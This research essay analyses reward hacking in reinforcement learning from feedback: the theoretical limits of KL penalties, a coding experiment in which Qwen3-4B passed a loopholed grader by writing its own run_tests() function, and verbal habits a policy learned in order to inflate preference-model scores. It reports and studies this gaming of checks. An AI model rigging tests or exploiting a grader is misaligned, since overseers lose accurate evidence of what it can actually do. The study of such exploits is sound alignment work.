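The KL penalty also has a theoretical weakness. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Their results depend on the *tail* of the reward, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare under the reference model. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

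In this construction, the policy has probability $10/t$ of giving a response that scores above $t$, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The high-scoring responses add at least 10 points to the average score, even though they become rarer as $t$ grows.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above $t$ | Reverse KL, heavy tail $t^{-2}$ | Reverse KL, light tail $e^{-t}$ | Forward KL, either tail |
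|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 | 0.00001 |

In the last row, the policy behaves normally in 99,999 responses out of 100,000. If the measured reward has a heavy tail, the policy gains at least 10 points of it with a KL divergence close to zero. If the high scores come from error, the policy's true value is practically unchanged. With a light tail, the same gain requires about 10 nats wherever the threshold lies, so a KL penalty can limit that gain.

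Kwa and colleagues analyse reverse KL. The last column applies the same construction to forward KL, and the result is worse. The policy moves very little probability away from ordinary responses, so the penalty goes to zero even when the reward has a light tail, as long as the reward has no upper limit. The three-answer example showed the same weakness, and here too the assumption of shared contexts makes the pretraining mix look better than it is.

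If $X$ and $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit. But the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' runs, so either an assumption fails there or training doesn't find the best policy. Kwa and colleagues think independence fails in practice, which seems right, since a reward model's errors tend to be largest on strange responses.

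They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which means they were light-tailed. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, yet it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Existing reward models of this type seem fairly safe from the catastrophic case, though only two were tested.

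The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but training may not find them. The unlimited version requires an unbounded reward, so it can't arise from an answer check that scores 0 or 1. Kwa and colleagues consider this failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller did. At a fixed divergence, a policy whose reward is already high gains more by making rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

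### A coding exploit in 2026

Two papers from October 2026 report more direct measurements. In the first, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a deliberate loophole. Each problem said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the model defined that function itself and it ran without an error, the response earned the same 3 points as a correct solution.

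Their method, *persona-preserving regularisation*, penalises reverse KL from the starting model only on responses that the policy writes with no system prompt (the standing instruction placed before each request), where the model shows what the team calls its default persona. The reward used a system prompt that told the model it was an expert Python programmer.

The team compared this with an ordinary KL penalty of the same weight, 0.05. They also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means describing the loophole to the model during training and instructing the model to use it. The table shows results averaged over four system prompts used at test time. Hacking means writing a wrong solution along with a `run_tests()` function that passes it.

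| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

Without a penalty, the model cheated in 54% of responses even when the system prompt forbade reward hacking. The ordinary KL penalty stopped the cheating completely but also prevented most of the improvement. Persona-preserving regularisation kept the improvement and beat the KL penalty under all four prompts, but the accuracy gaps are only about four points on 150 test problems with three random seeds. The team also tested only one weight for the KL penalty. For its own method, it tried weights down to 0.01 and found that larger ones mainly reduced accuracy, so a weaker KL penalty might have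 done better too.

The policy that maximises the penalised reward would probably still cheat. On a problem that the model can't solve, cheating raises the reward by 3 points. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty cancels this gain only if it comes to 60 nats before weighting, which would mean that the starting model cheats about once in $10^{26}$ attempts. Defining a short function whose name appears in the problem is surely less rare than that. GRPO rescales rewards, so the figure is only a rough guide.

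More likely, the penalties kept the policy from finding the exploit and repeating it during its 200 updates. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the penalty makes the policy less likely to sample an exploit, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. If so, the penalties slowed learning selectively, since accuracy still rose. A longer run, or a comparison with ordinary GRPO stopped just before the cheating begins, would show whether the exploit eventually appears.

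Like the pretraining mix, persona-preserving regularisation restrains the policy in one context and relies on shared weights to affect another. The two contexts in Zhao and colleagues' work were fairly close, because the model was responding to a user's message in both. A web page is much further from a programming request, and they didn't test pretraining text.

They did test a likelihood loss in supervised fine-tuning. They trained models on examples of reward hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and simultaneously on the original model's own responses without a system prompt. For Qwen3-4B, this replay largely confined hacking to the training prompt, where it rose from 69.0% to 85.1%, while hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 9.2%. InstructGPT's bias tests showed a similar pattern, with the base model's behaviour returning mainly on text without instructions.

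The supervised and reinforcement learning results probably differ because supervised examples can teach any exploit, even one the model would almost never have tried, whereas a reward can only teach an exploit that the policy has already tried.

### Penalties for named habits

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, took a different approach and changed the reward itself. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on clinical counselling and creative writing, using reward models built from human preferences. In their method, Dynalize, a second language model reads 32 of the policy's responses every five steps and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty to a list each time. A third model then checks every response, and the reward becomes

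$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x, y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. A penalty leaves the list when the policy no longer triggers it.

The team compared the reward model's score with outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories, rather than using a single hacking rate as in the coding experiment.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score near the end |
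|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, quality rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments four years earlier. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". More than 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the habits Dynalize had listed. They averaged over four per reply, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

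Dynalize reached a best score of 3.92 on counselling, while stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 3.69. Its best score on stories was also higher. Slower training alone can't explain these higher scores. Changing the reward seems to have made the exploits less rewarding than better writing, although the results table gives no spread across repeated runs, and language models did the judging.

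Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons to its original 30,000. The new comparisons targeted the discovered habits, but the policy exploited new habits, and quality fell again.

Both kinds of run included the KL term from Kimi K2.5, which limits how far the model moves in each step but not in total, and the exploits spread anyway. The team didn't compare Dynalize against a penalty on distance from a frozen model or against a pretraining mix.

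### Does staying close to a base model prevent bad plans?

These results help with the LessWrong dispute over whether closeness to a base model prevents bizarre plans or only unnatural sentences. The questioner defended the first view by arguing that a model rewarded in training for carrying people out of a burning building by the front door won't suddenly blow up the building to get them out faster, unless something similar has worked before.

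The coding experiment supports this defence. An ordinary KL penalty prevented fake test functions even though they are fluent code, because the starting model almost never wrote them and the policy had little chance to learn that they earned reward.

The counselling experiment shows where the defence fails. If a frozen reference model begins one reply in a thousand with "Okay" and the policy does so 60% of the time, that habit adds only about 3.5 nats of KL divergence per reply. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, this reduces the reward by 0.07 points. Small habits like this incur little penalty, and they are easy to find in training because the policy already shows them occasionally.

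A KL penalty makes a dangerous plan harder to discover if the plan requires an action that the base model almost never takes, but it barely penalises a plan made up of ordinary steps. The person who started the LessWrong discussion conceded that developers want to limit changes in outcomes, and that limiting changes in actions is only a substitute. Kwa and colleagues discuss a similar proposal to penalise changes in the situations that a policy reaches instead of changes in its actions, but they argue that KL divergence has the same weakness there when rewards are heavy-tailed.

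### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed here compares reinforcement learning with and without pretraining text while tracking both measured and true reward. Claims about how the mix affects reward exploitation are therefore inferences from the form of the mix and from tests of other regularisers.

A direct test would take fairly few resources with the gold-model setup. Researchers could train the same policy against the same proxy with $\gamma$ at zero and at several higher values, each with and without a KL penalty. If the mix only slows training, the gold score will reach the same peak in every run, but later when $\gamma$ is higher. If the mix makes exploits less attractive, the peak will be higher.

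KL distance would be a poor measure for this comparison. Gao and colleagues found that different training methods use very different amounts of KL for the same gain, and a policy can move in directions that affect neither reward. Pretraining text could cause such movement. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score would avoid this problem. The test should also include an exploit written in fluent text, since a mix that only prevented gibberish would otherwise look better than it is.
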